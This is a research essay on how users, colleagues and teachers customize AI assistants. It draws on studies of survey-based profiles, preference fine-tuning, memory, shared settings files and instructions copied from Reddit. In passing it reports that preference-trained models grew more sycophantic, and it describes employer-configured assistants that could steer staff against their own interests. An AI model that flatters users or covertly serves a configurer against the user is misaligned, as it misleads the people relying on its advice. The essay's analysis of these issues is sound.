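| Facts about the user | Name and occupation | Age, income, health, work, recent life events, diet and more |
| The user's values | Only if the user raises them | Moral views, guiding values, politics, spirituality, goals |
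| How the assistant should behave | Traits and free text | Nothing |
| Who writes the text for the model | The user, with suggested words | Gemini, from the user's answers |

Questions about the user are easier to answer, because most people know their own job and beliefs better than they know what they want from software. But somebody then has to decide how the answers should affect the assistant. In one example from the DeepMind instructions, a recent mathematics graduate who is also a practising Buddhist asks for career advice. The researchers tell the model that the degree is the more relevant fact. Many Buddhists would disagree, since earning a living in the right way is part of Buddhist teaching. The system has information about the user's values but sets it aside because of a rule that the user never sees.

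Coverage can also be broad but shallow. The survey's direct question on religion is whether the person is "spiritual or religious", yes or no, which puts an observant Muslim and an occasional meditator in the same group. The question on diet, with halal and kosher among its options, separates religious traditions better. Ratings of importance also don't show which value comes first when two conflict. A participant can give the top score both to choosing their own goals and to honouring their parents, but the decision about a care home depends on which comes first. A question about such a conflict would be more useful than two separate ratings.

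A good question about values could bring an assistant much closer to what its users want. In the earlier distance model, a single default left people an average of 0.25 from their ideal on the line from personal freedom to family duty. One question with three evenly spaced answers would reduce this to 1/12, or about 0.083, for those who answer it. If only the 10% who find a settings page answer, the overall average falls only to 0.233. If the company asks everyone at first use and 60% answer, it falls to 0.15. These figures assume that people answer accurately and that the assistant acts on their answers.

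Set-up questions could also help people who don't know that they may ask OpenAI's models to answer from a particular viewpoint. A question such as "Should I answer religious questions from within a tradition?" would show them the option and let them state their preference. OpenAI's form had no such question. *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's guidance for people who use ChatGPT at work, instead suggests stating preferences about tone, level of detail and areas of focus.

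### Feeling known without finding the assistant more useful

The DeepMind trial tested whether a detailed profile makes users think better of an assistant. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and analysed results from 992 people who completed the study. Each person talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers set the topics, which included personal boundaries, forgiveness and planning a difficult conversation.

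Everybody had filled in the survey beforehand, believing it was to check whether they could take part. The researchers assigned people at random to three groups. In the survey group, the model received a profile made from the person's answers. In the memory group, it received a summary of the earlier days' conversations. In the control group, it received no personal information.

The survey group agreed more strongly than the control group with statements such as that the assistant "seemed to know me well". The difference was 0.94 of a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.79 standard deviations (*d*), which is large for research of this kind. But the survey group did not find the assistant more competent, more appropriate in its behaviour or more useful. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days, so familiarity seems to have improved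 people's opinion of the assistant whether or not it knew anything about them.

| Compared with the control group | Survey group | Memory group |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant knew them | More (*d* = 0.79) | More (*d* = 0.67) |
| Found it competent or useful | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Felt close to it | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Would act on its advice, first day | Less (*d* = −0.41) | Less (*d* = −0.35) |
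| Comfortable asking a human expert, after the trial | More (*d* = 0.29) | No clear difference |
| Regretted sharing information | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The most surprising result is that, after the first conversation, members of the survey group were less willing than the control group to say they would act on the assistant's advice, by 0.39 of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect size of −0.41 makes the difference look somewhat larger than it was, because Akbulut and colleagues divided it by only the variation left after accounting for stable differences between people. The gap then narrowed by about 0.05 of a point a day, which would leave roughly half of it on the fifth day. The evidence for this narrowing is weak, because it only just reached statistical significance in an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance and did not correct for multiple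 comparisons.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant may seem presumptuous if it appears to know people before building rapport with them. The memory group's first-day results cast doubt on this. Its model had no earlier conversations to use that day, yet its members were almost as reluctant as the survey group, at 0.34 of a point below the control group. Both groups' models had received the same long set of personalization instructions, including one that very few replies should be generic. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the first-day difference. If so, the survey answers account for only about 0.05 of a point. People may trust a model's advice less when it has been told to tailor its replies, even if it has no information about them to use.

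In the versions that Akbulut and colleagues published, the personalized prompts also include instructions to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophizing, which the other prompts lack. A cleaner test would give every group the same instructions and vary only the profile.

The trial is better evidence about usefulness, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also chose the topics and told the model to let the user lead, which may have left a profile with little to add. They did not measure whether the advice moved closer to each person's values. Someone who rates family loyalty highly might have received advice that respected it without rating the conversation as more useful on a five-point scale.

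We can learn little from the trial about quick set-up, which is what a busy or unconfident user needs. The researchers paid participants 20 dollars an hour to complete the survey, and the median time was 26 minutes. They excluded 82 of the 1,381 people who finished it for skipping too many questions or giving nearly the same answer throughout. They had set these cut-offs after checking which profiles were long and detailed enough to use. The exclusions are sensible in a study about data quality, but a company's customers include people who skip questions and click through the rest, and the researchers removed such people before the trial began. About 65% of those who remained had a university degree, and the published results do not compare people by education.

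### Stating preferences and choosing between answers

Another approach is to show people several replies and let them pick, so they never have to describe what they want. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with written profiles. The study builds on PRISM, a collection of preferences gathered in 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave, described their own values, and rated replies from various models. Two years later, 530 of them returned to test models that the researchers had adapted using this information.

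Their written preferences were mostly about how the assistant should behave. People wanted it to be honest, accurate, unbiased, polite and clear, and some asked for sources or for no swearing. Kirk and colleagues found that the statements varied along six main dimensions: length, factual reliability, civility, neutrality, restrictions on content, and human warmth. None is about how to weigh family against work. But the researchers had asked for "characteristics, personality traits or features" and for content that people didn't want to see, so the narrow range of answers may reflect the question as much as what people care about.

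The preferences were stable. When participants saw their old statements again, 92% agreed they were still accurate, although nearly half made some edits. Only one theme, a wish for guidance adapted to the individual, became clearly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%. A set-up form could therefore remain useful for years, at least for preferences like these.

Each returning participant talked to four versions of a model without knowing which was which. The base version was Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, with no adaptation. The prompted version had a system prompt containing either basic demographic facts about the person or those facts plus the person's own statement and a profile written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers made the other two by fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. They trained one on everyone's choices and the other on the same choices with a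 record of who had made them.

To do this, the personal version represents each user as a mixture of ten shared patterns:

*e* = *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*V*₁₀

Here the *V*s are patterns that the system learns from the whole group, the *w*s are one person's weights, and *e* is the result, which the model receives before the conversation. Training adjusts the patterns, the weights and the model to make the answers a person chose more likely and those they rejected less likely. If training doubles the probability of a chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with the study's settings, the model's implied probability of predicting that choice correctly rises from 50% to about 67%. Half of the training signal uses the person's own weights and half uses a generic user's weights, which the system then uses for newcomers.

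| Version | Favourite after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the base version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with personal weights | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everybody's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | – |
| Information about the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Both fine-tuned versions did better than the base version, and the prompted version did worse. The prompted version's result is the most relevant to set-up questions, which usually produce a written profile in the system prompt. That version also gave the shortest replies, and people preferred longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. They caution that they used small models and had not optimised the prompts, and that prompting probably works better with leading models.

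In the prompted version, a profile that included stated preferences and past choices averaged a rating of 59, compared with 52 for demographic facts alone. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences among their prompting methods as minimal, but the direction makes sense because a person's age and education are poor clues to how they want an assistant to behave.

Training on everybody's choices produced about three quarters of the gain from personal fine-tuning. Knowing the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100. This is encouraging for people who never customize anything, because the company can give them most of the improvement through a better default. It also means the study only weakly supports learning each person's tastes.

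### Can choices speak for people who struggle to describe what they want?

Kirk and colleagues print a statement by one participant, a retired man with a vocational education, who wrote that people are stronger in unity and more likely to reach their goals through teamwork. This is almost useless as an instruction to an assistant. His choices between replies were more informative. GPT-4o inferred from them that he favoured concise, factual replies and tended to reject wordy or opinionated ones, a fairly clear preference that he didn't have to put into words.

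In the same profile, GPT-4o wrote that he puts collective achievement above individualism, a comparison his printed statement doesn't make. An assistant that relied on this sentence might steer him towards his family's wishes and away from his own. He could correct the sentence if he saw it. The ten weights of a fine-tuned model would be harder to correct, because a user couldn't interpret them.

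Choosing also takes effort. The original 1,500 participants gave 68,371 ratings, or about 46 each. People are also inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's scores for four conversations with the same person's ranking of them, and the favourite matched only 69% of the time. A system that learned from a few clicks could easily treat a passing mood as a lasting preference.

People's choices also favour some qualities they might not ask for. Another AI model rated the fine-tuned versions half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after the researchers controlled for length and other traits. Yet many had asked for honesty and impartiality in their written statements. For someone who knows little about a subject, the written request may be the better guide, since it is easier to recognise honesty as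 a good rule than to tell which of two replies is honest.

Finally, people can choose only between the replies the model generates. If both replies about the care home put the daughter's career first, a user who thinks her father should come first can't express that by choosing either one. Companies could reduce this problem by writing pairs of replies that reflect different values. Each pair would then work as a set-up question whose answers are example replies, which would probably suit people who find abstract ratings difficult.

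PRISM-X does not establish whether this group would benefit. About 60% of the returning participants had a degree, and only 3% rated their English as intermediate or basic. The main results also do not show whether people who wrote vague statements gained more from fine-tuning than those who wrote clear ones, the most important comparison here.

### Memory as an alternative to asking

An assistant can also adapt without any set-up by saving details from past conversations. Users don't have to fill in a form or decide what to ask for, so memory can work for people who never open the settings. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) suggests that memory already makes assistants respond differently to different people.

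Researchers asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, enter 13 questions and copy back the answers. The researchers then put the same questions to the same models directly, with no account or history. Real accounts produced more varied recommendations on all nine questions about things like films, restaurants and companies. When asked for companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without an account and 35% of the time in people's own accounts.

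More varied answers aren't necessarily better suited to the user. The answers also varied more on two medical exam questions that each had only one right option, and on one of these, users between them received all four options. The variety could also have causes other than memory, since the ChatGPT and Gemini apps add instructions and features that a direct request to the model lacks.

The researchers also asked participants to copy out their custom instructions, but their paper does not report what share had written any. That share would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers had told people to switch memory on and invited those without custom instructions to add some during the survey. Half of those who began the survey dropped out, and some said they were reluctant to log in to a chatbot account or create one. People who are wary of sharing information with these companies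 are therefore probably missing from the results.

In the DeepMind trial, memory made people feel almost as well known as the survey did, even though it used none of their 26 minutes of survey answers. Memory may also have led them to reveal more. The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, though the difference in overall averages narrowly missed statistical significance. The memory group did not describe its conversations as more intimate, so people may not have noticed they were sharing more.

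Memory is also less suitable for learning a user's values. It records what comes up in conversation, and someone who asks mainly about recipes and spreadsheets reveals little about their values. Even if a model has learned a user's religion, under OpenAI's rules it should not start answering from that religion's perspective unless asked.

### Effort, control and privacy

Kirk and colleagues asked participants how useful they would find six sources of personalization, how comfortable they would be with each, and how much control each would leave them. Average ratings out of 100 were higher for sources that people supply deliberately.

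| What the assistant would learn from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's own words | 76 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 73 |
| All past conversations | 64 |
| Demographic facts | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Physical reactions, such as facial expressions | 36 |

The most acceptable source also takes the most skill. Past conversations take no extra work, and participants thought them fairly useful but rated them lower on control. Participants were judging short descriptions, and people often accept in practice what they dislike in a survey. Still, their answers suggest that users would rather have help saying what they want than a system that infers it.

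Set-up questions fall between these sources, and how much personal information they require depends on how the company words them. A skilled writer can tell an assistant, "Assume that I will look after my mother at home", without revealing anything about their religion, income or health. A less skilled user who relies on a survey like DeepMind's must disclose all three, along with their politics, so that a model can guess at the same instruction. The people who most need help with customization would then have to give up the most personal information to get it.

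Setup questions can ask how the assistant should behave, such as "When family and career conflict, which should I raise first?" The answer reveals something about the user's values to the company, but far less than a full personality profile would. It also becomes an instruction that the user can recognise and change.

Akbulut and colleagues recommend giving people an easy way to find and delete information they have already shared. In their own trial, however, they told the model not to mention that it had the survey. This probably made the conversations more natural, but participants who received odd advice could not trace it to an answer they had given. The model in OpenAI's job-offer example shows users its assumption, which gives them more control but also more work, because they have to read the assumption and decide whether it is right.

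## Colleagues and teachers who configure software for others

In offices and classrooms, people often use software that a colleague or teacher has already set up for them, instead of filling in a company's set-up form on their own. The colleague or teacher may understand their work far better than OpenAI or Google can, and the user may not have to set anything up. Researchers began studying this kind of help long before chatbots, when office workers were learning to adapt their email and drawing programs.

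### Borrowed settings at work

Wendy Mackay (1990), in *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software*, followed 18 people in a corporate research laboratory who used an experimental program to sort their email. They wrote if-then rules, such as moving every message from a certain sender into a folder. One of the laboratory's most technical members wrote almost 100. A few programmers copied individual rules from this collection into their own, including one that deleted groups of dull messages. Another colleague copied the entire set, quickly found that it didn't suit him, and stopped using the program for many months.

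A man with no computer training had more success. He simplified the rules that technical staff used and passed them to another non-technical colleague with similar needs.

Mackay then studied 51 staff members of Project Athena, which ran a network of more than 1,000 workstations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They included secretaries, managers and programmers, and they could change fonts, menus, keyboard commands and the arrangement of windows by editing settings files. Over three quarters had received such files from other people when they joined. Most (78%) made some changes, but only 11% worked through their settings systematically, all of whom were current or former programmers.

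In *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, Mackay (1991) reports that all 51 users she studied had borrowed at least some settings from colleagues. When she asked what kept them from customizing, 63% mentioned lack of time and 33% said it was too hard.

Everybody borrowed settings files, including people who would never have written one. The least technical staff borrowed from the most colleagues. Some of the files came from people Mackay calls translators, who simplified experts' files for particular colleagues and talked to those colleagues directly.

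| Job at Project Athena | Colleagues borrowed from (average) | Colleagues lent to (average) | Share who were translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Managers | 2.6 | 1.4 | 20% |
| Other staff | 2.3 | 2.1 | 25% |
| Applications programmers | 1.9 | 3.8 | 38% |
| Systems programmers | 1.8 | 2.3 | 8% |

### Turning an expert's settings into usable ones

The systems programmers had the most expertise, but they were not the most useful people to copy from. Many of them let anyone copy their files, and several liked this because they didn't have to talk to the people using the files. Their files were often complex and rarely suited other staff, but many people adopted them anyway to avoid learning how to make their own.

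Translators started from the work a colleague had to do. They looked for settings that solved a practical problem, often in an expert's file, and made a shorter version for that job. They had less training than the experts, so their files were more likely to contain errors. Newcomers were the most likely to receive these files. In Athena's administration group, a manager discovered that one translator's files were faulty and confusing. She told her staff to ignore them and took over the job herself, but never told the translator.

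In *Gardeners and Gurus*, Gantt and Nardi (1992) interviewed 24 people at seven companies and found similar intermediaries among people who used computers for technical drawing. Two engineers designing a lamp lens, for example, needed to draw parabolas, which their program could not do. They knew the mathematics and worked with a colleague who knew how to write macros, short programs that automate a series of commands, to create one that could. In *An Ethnographic Study of Distributed Problem Solving in Spreadsheet Development*, Nardi and Miller (1990) had already found that nearly all the spreadsheets in the workplaces they studied came from this kind of collaboration.

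Three of the seven companies had given some employees an official or semi-official role helping colleagues. One company called some of these people "gardeners". A gardener who saw a useful macro would test it, correct it if necessary and distribute it to the whole group. Gantt and Nardi did not find the faulty files that Mackay had seen, which they attributed to the greater technical skill of the people they met. They judged that the benefits of gardeners far outweighed the costs, though they relied on interviews with people found through referrals and did not measure productivity. They also saw a risk that full-time gardeners would lose touch with the work they supported.

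Language models have since made the technical half of the job much easier, because anyone can write "answer briefly" without learning a macro language. Knowing how a group works is still difficult. In interviews for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), people described a shared AI agent that cluttered documents and chat spaces because it missed the unwritten rules of their work, and colleagues had to fix its mistakes. An intermediary who knows those rules can write some of them down. People who copy from strangers usually have no such help, although *Online Customization Sharing Ecosystems* (Haraty, McGrenere and Bunt, 2017) found a range of roles among people who share customizations online.

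### Keeping borrowed settings up to date

At Athena, a person could copy a colleague's file or link to it. A copy stayed the same until its new owner edited it, while a link led to the colleague's current version, so the user automatically received every improvement, new mistake and change of taste.

A software update then replaced Athena's standard window manager, the program that controls how windows look and respond. Of the 40 people in Mackay's study who faced the change, 78% kept their old way of working, either by returning to the old program or by making the new one imitate it. One translator resented the change so much that he emailed his group instructions for going back, and later sent instructions for making the new program behave like the old one.

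The remaining 22%, about nine people, learned the new program. None of them had customized the old one. Seven non-technical staff were dismayed by the new program but did not realise that they, like their colleagues, could change it, and nobody had told them.

Mackay's list of barriers probably understates this problem. Only three of the 51 people (6%) told her they didn't know what was possible, but people who have never heard of an option are unlikely to say that not knowing about it holds them back.

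Others may know that they can change a borrowed setting but hesitate to alter a colleague's work. *Evolution in the Adoption and Use of Collaborative Technologies* (Dourish, 1999) describes how MacLean and colleagues dealt with this at EuroPARC, a Xerox research laboratory in Cambridge. In their Buttons project, reported in 1990, a button was an on-screen object that ran code when someone pressed it. People could email each other buttons, and heavy users had as many as fifty.

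Later versions separated the values a user might want to change from the code, which suited people who could not program. With a button for printing, for instance, someone could enter the name of a different printer without touching the instructions for sending a document to it. Gantt and Nardi also noticed that less experienced users adapted macros mainly by changing values, and recommended designing examples so that such small edits achieve a lot.

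The group at EuroPARC also needed a social rule that a button from a colleague was "your button", so the recipient was free to modify it. Without that rule, editable values would have helped only people bold enough to change them.

### What instructors want to change

A teacher who sets up a chatbot for a class does much the same job as a translator. In *Bespoke Bots*, Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what such teachers want to control. They collected 182 prompts and descriptions of chatbot features from public sources for educators, including collections by Microsoft, Anthropic and several universities. Two researchers independently labelled the purpose of each item, then settled their disagreements and grouped the labels into ten kinds of customization.

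In the summer of 2025 the researchers interviewed ten university teachers of science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each imagined a perfect chatbot for their own course, then sorted ten cards by priority, one for each kind of customization. They could rank no more than three as high.

| Kind of customization | Example | High | Medium | Low or not important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course material | Answer from the lecture slides | 6 | 4 | 0 |
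| Teaching strategy | Give hints before answers | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Community sharing | Offer a template to other courses | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Personalization | Adapt to a student's skill level | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Course management | Answer questions about deadlines | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Constraints | Refuse certain kinds of question | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Task | Generate practice questions | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| User environment | Work inside the class's chat program | 2 | 4 | 4 |
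| Persona and tone | Speak as a fellow student | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Content format | Use tables or diagrams | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Tone, the main thing ChatGPT's presets offer, came near the bottom of the instructors' priorities. One instructor objected to giving the chatbot any persona because he feared that students would form relationships with it and withdraw from other people. The instructors cared more about the chatbot's knowledge and teaching method. A physics teacher was annoyed when a custom chatbot used a different symbol for a quantity than his course did. Only someone who knew the course could have prevented that, so a preset would not have helped.

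Choosing a teaching strategy requires a judgment about what is good for students, so it involves much more than choosing a manner. One instructor wanted "some friction" for struggling students instead of the direct answers they would get from ChatGPT. Another was wary of personalization in large classes because she thought students sometimes need to run into a difficulty and work through it. But an instructor who taught calculus to thousands of students wanted more personalization to keep them motivated.

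The sample is small, and everyone in it had already experimented with AI in teaching, so the rankings are better evidence of how much such instructors disagree than of how common each view is. Several said they would choose differently for different courses, so even a teacher's own template might need changing from one term to the next.

Hou and colleagues found sharing less often than any other kind of customization in the 182 items, partly because of what they counted. A prompt that asks a chatbot to give hints seldom mentions sharing the prompt, even when it comes from a public library built for sharing prompts. The interviews are more informative. All ten instructors were willing to share their configurations and thought only students' work should stay private, but they had no efficient way to browse and adapt what colleagues had made. One said that most teachers gladly share materials,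 but "adoption is hard" because she has to fit other people's materials into her own class. The staff Mackay studied had the same difficulty with experts' files.

### What happens when a course supplies the assistant

A student whose course provides an assistant doesn't need to find a settings page or know what to ask for. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) reports that students in one such course sent the assistant an average of 43.9 queries each over seven weeks, or about six a week. In Smeaton's deployment elsewhere, students averaged 19.5 queries over twelve weeks, fewer than two a week.

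The motion picture assistant cost about €841, or roughly €20 per student. Only €6.23 of this paid for use of the AI model, and a smaller server would have cut the total by at least 40%. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a university. Someone still has to prepare and maintain the assistant, and instructors in Hou and colleagues' study said they had little spare time.

An average number of queries doesn't show whether some students never used the assistant, and frequent use doesn't show that it helped. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* also compares results from other courses. After one university introduced an assistant called HiTA, its developers reported smaller performance gaps between students, though other changes might explain this. Students who were more confident in their own abilities made less use of another assistant, OwlMentor. This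 is an encouraging sign that such assistants can reach less confident students, who might never customize one themselves. However, how often students used OwlMentor wasn't clearly related to how much they learned, so those it reached may not have gained much.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) has the strongest design among these studies. Random assignment makes it much easier to separate the effect of an assistant from the effect of a student's keenness. The improvement named in the title is in learning, which is different from how well an assistant matches the way students want it to behave. For example, a tutor that withholds answers may teach students more but be less like the tutor they want.

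Instructors interviewed for the trial saw use rise sharply as assignment deadlines approached. About a quarter of them described changes in students' contact with staff. One noticed far fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits during office hours. Another thought this might be more efficient but regretted the loss of interaction. The loss could eventually affect the assistant too, because teachers learn what confuses students partly from those emails and visits. Without them, teachers may lose touch with what students need from the assistant.

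### When somebody else has chosen

When one person configures an assistant for a group, everyone in the group can get closer to what they want. Suppose a scale runs from 0, an assistant that gives the answer at once, to 1, an assistant that offers only hints, and a class's preferences are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4. A general default of 0.5 is on average 0.2 away from those preferences. A teacher who knows the class and sets the assistant to 0.3 reduces the average distance to 0.05 for confident and unconfident students alike.

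A teacher who believes students learn by struggling might set it at 0.8. The average distance then rises to 0.5, more than twice the distance under the general default. The teacher may still be right. Hou and colleagues cite CodeAid, an assistant that explains computer code but avoids direct answers, as having deepened students' understanding. In that case the assistant serves the students' education but isn't adapted to their wishes.

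The arrangement also moves inequality from individuals to groups. If everyone in a class has the same tutor, skilled writers lose their advantage, but the quality of that tutor depends on the teacher's time and ability, which vary between classes. Athena's administration group had little technical skill of its own, so a poor translator affected everyone in it.

Employers raise a harder problem because their interests can conflict with those of the person using the assistant. For example, an employee might ask her company's assistant whether to request shorter hours so that she can look after her father. If the company has told the assistant to discourage such requests, or merely to put the team's needs first, she might mistake an answer that suits the company for neutral advice. Even if she could change these instructions, she might see them as her employer's recommendation or order.

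An assistant that a school or employer configures starts out as a new default, but it can still become the user's own choice. Gantt and Nardi interviewed a drafter called Carol who had never customized her software. She enjoyed checking drawings and was content to leave the computer to a colleague who liked it. Another user hadn't customized anything either, but only because his manager insisted on keeping to established conventions. A count of customized settings would not distinguish Carol, who had delegated a job she didn't want, from the other user, who had no say.

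A reasonable test is whether the person knows roughly what someone else has chosen for them and could have had something different without much trouble. A secretary who asks a translator to set up her email easily passes this test, but a student who must use the course's tutor and cannot see its instructions fails it, even if the tutor suits her.

If that student had the right to inspect the instructions, she could find out that her tutor withholds answers on purpose. She could then argue with the teacher instead of concluding that she had asked badly. Teachers have good reason to hide some things, such as model solutions, but they could keep those separate and publish the tutor's rules of behaviour.

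Editing is harder to allow. Athena's staff could change any line of a file they had copied. A student using a custom GPT cannot do the same, because its maker's instructions take priority over the student's. A teacher could instead leave some values open, as in Buttons. Students might choose the language, the difficulty and whether an explanation starts from a principle or an example, while the rule against solving graded work stays fixed. This would also suit people who can change a value but could not write a full set of instructions.

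The right to leave means being able to use an ordinary assistant, or none, without losing marks or access to necessary help. This right is less useful to students who can't afford the alternative and employees whose company blocks every other assistant. People also leave when they graduate or change jobs. If they can take a copy of the instructions, they keep benefiting from the teacher's or colleague's work and can finally edit all of it.

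Unless someone points these rights out, they would mostly help people who already know what they want changed. The seven staff at Athena could have returned to their old window manager but never knew it, while members of another group learned how from a colleague's email. A teacher who introduces a tutor could spend a few minutes showing the class the tutor's instructions, which values students can change and how to switch it off.

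## Instructions and skill files copied from other users

People without a helpful colleague or teacher can look for ready-made settings online. In the simplest case, someone finds custom instructions on a forum or in a prompt library, a public collection of instructions for language models, and pastes them into the assistant's settings. This takes a minute and no writing skill. But unlike the translators at Project Athena, the stranger who wrote the instructions doesn't know the person copying them or what that person needs.

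### One copied instruction, line by line

Andrew Chen, who writes a newsletter about technology companies, describes copying another user's instructions in *When AI is too verbose, full of repetition and says sorry*. He was tired of ChatGPT's long and apologetic answers, so he searched Reddit for popular custom instructions and chose a list of 13 lines. The list dates from when ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021.

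| Line | What it asks for | Preference or assumption that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never mention being an AI | Reminders are annoying |
| 2 | Use no words of regret, such as "sorry", in any context | Apologies waste space |
| 3 | Say only "I don't know" about anything after September 2021 or beyond its knowledge | The reader doesn't need a reason |
| 4 | Leave out disclaimers about not being a professional | The reader knows when to consult one |
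| 5 | Avoid repetition | Once is enough, even for a learner |
| 6 | Never suggest looking elsewhere | The answer should be complete in itself |
| 7 | Work out the user's intent from the key points of a question | ChatGPT may read between the lines |
| 8 | Break complex problems into steps and explain each | Thoroughness matters more than speed |
| 9 | Give several perspectives or solutions | Options are better than a verdict |
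| 10 | Ask when a question is unclear | The reader will put up with questions first |
| 11 | Cite credible sources, with links | The reader wants to check claims |
| 12 | Correct earlier mistakes | Few people would object |
| 13 | End with three follow-up questions in bold | The reader has time to explore |

The list only partly suits Chen's purpose. He wanted shorter answers, but lines 8, 9 and 13 make answers longer, and he liked line 13 so much that he raised the number of questions to five. Line 6 conflicts with line 11, because a link to a source is a suggestion to look elsewhere. Line 2 could spoil a letter of condolence. Line 3 is outdated, and anyone who pastes it today tells a much newer model to deny knowing about the last five years.

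Lines 4 and 6 carry the most risk for a less-skilled user. Whoever wrote them may know when a question needs a doctor or a lawyer, but someone who copies them and then asks about a cough that has lasted six weeks may not, and has told ChatGPT not to suggest seeing a doctor.

Chen then merged this list with a second one, from Twitter. Its author wanted ChatGPT to treat the user as an expert in every subject, value good arguments over authorities, skip moral lectures, and recommend only products as carefully made as Apple's. These sound like the tastes of a confident, fairly well-off technology enthusiast. The merged text contradicts itself, because the first list calls for a plain "I don't know" and the second allows speculation if ChatGPT labels it. Chen knew which lines he liked and could change the others. A beginner is more likely to paste the whole text, as one of Mackay's office workers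 did with a colleague's entire set of email rules.

Some authors warn readers that their instructions reflect personal preferences. sunny m. shares an instruction for concise answers in *First principles chatGPT responses* and explains that it calls for difficult words because the writer wants to expand their own vocabulary. A reader with weaker English who skipped the explanation would get shorter answers that were harder to understand.

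### What Reddit users ask for

*Epistemic Alignment* (2025) draws on 128 custom instructions and similar prompts from Reddit communities about ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers searched two years of posts, using an OpenAI model to pick out comments that contained real instructions. A second model labelled each instruction with the problems it addressed, from a list of ten, and two human experts checked the labels. All ten problems are epistemic, meaning they concern how an assistant finds and conveys knowledge.

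| Problem | Something a user asked for |
|---|---|
| Needing skill to write prompts | Reason carefully before every answer |
| Knowing when not to answer | Admit a lack of confidence instead of risking an error |
| Range of viewpoints | Give varied views on contentious subjects |
| Hedging | Leave out moral advice and qualifiers |
| Dependence on context | Use a formal tone for professional matters |
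| Ambiguous questions | Ask for details before answering |
| Knowing the user | Match the user's level of understanding |
| Sycophancy | Have opinions that may differ from the user's |
| Choosing the right tool | Run code when a task requires accuracy |
| Checking sources | Support claims with credible citations |

About 92% of the instructions addressed at least one of these problems and 80% addressed several. This supports the researchers' list less strongly than they suggest, because they drew it up from philosophy beforehand and some of its categories are broad enough to fit almost any instruction. People who post long comments about custom instructions are also unusually interested in them, so the sample is poor evidence of what most users want.

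The study is more convincing on what the platforms' menus left out. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users ask for citation standards, expressions of uncertainty or a balance of perspectives in free text, but neither offered a specific control for these or a way to check whether the assistant had applied a preference. OpenAI has since added finer controls to ChatGPT, but they cover only style. A person who copies a good instruction from Reddit can therefore change more about the assistant's answers than the presets allow, including things they would never have thought to request.

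Most of the published examples are about how to reach and support an answer, and none is about how to weigh a parent's needs against a career. The closest is the request to leave out moral advice, which keeps ChatGPT away from moral questions instead of changing how it answers them.

### Advice that spreads without a test

The same researchers describe three popular theories about how to control a model. Some users list its bad habits and forbid each one. Others assign it the role of an expert. A third group treats it as a machine with adjustable settings, and one user's instruction included the line "temperature: 0.2". Temperature is a real setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words, but the software around the model sets it, so writing the number in an instruction doesn't change it. A beginner would have no reason to suspect this, and might even trust the line more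 because it looks technical.

The researchers call this kind of sharing folklore, since people copy instructions out of trust in the community, though no one has measured their effects. Advice against flattery is an example. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one ChatGPT user recommends asking neutral questions that don't reveal the preferred answer. Another recommends describing the behaviour you want instead of the behaviour you don't. A third had ChatGPT save an "initiative mode" that a single word would switch on.

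The most obvious instruction is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. *SWAY* (2026) tested this and found that it had little effect overall and made some models more sycophantic. The test required one-word, yes-or-no answers, so the instruction might work better in an ordinary conversation, but someone who copies it from a forum cannot assume that it works.

### Does the assistant follow the instruction?

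Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025), in *Offscript*, built a tool to find out. They started from the same Reddit collection, which they count as 115 instructions, and removed role-play requests and attempts to get round safety rules. That left 65. The tool works in four steps:

1. It gives one instruction to the target model, GPT-5 Chat, as a system prompt.
2. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, acts as an auditor. It asks questions that might expose a failure and adapts them to the replies.
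3. The auditor flags any conversation in which it judges that a reply broke the instruction.
4. People review the flagged conversations.

The auditor flagged at least one conversation as a possible violation for 84.6% of the instructions. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as 86.4% of conversations.) Both human reviewers saw a violation in only 22.2% of the flagged conversations, and at least one did in 48.1%, so the auditor's figure mostly reflects suspected violations rather than confirmed ones. The reviewers also agreed only moderately more often than chance, which suggests that it is often unclear what counts as following an instruction.

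Some of the flags were unfair. One user had asked for Australian spelling, and the auditor then told the model to reproduce American spellings word for word. Another had asked for brevity, but when the auditor requested three paragraphs, GPT-5 Chat wrote them, as most people would want. On the other hand, the reviewers looked only at flagged conversations, so the results leave out any violations the auditor missed.

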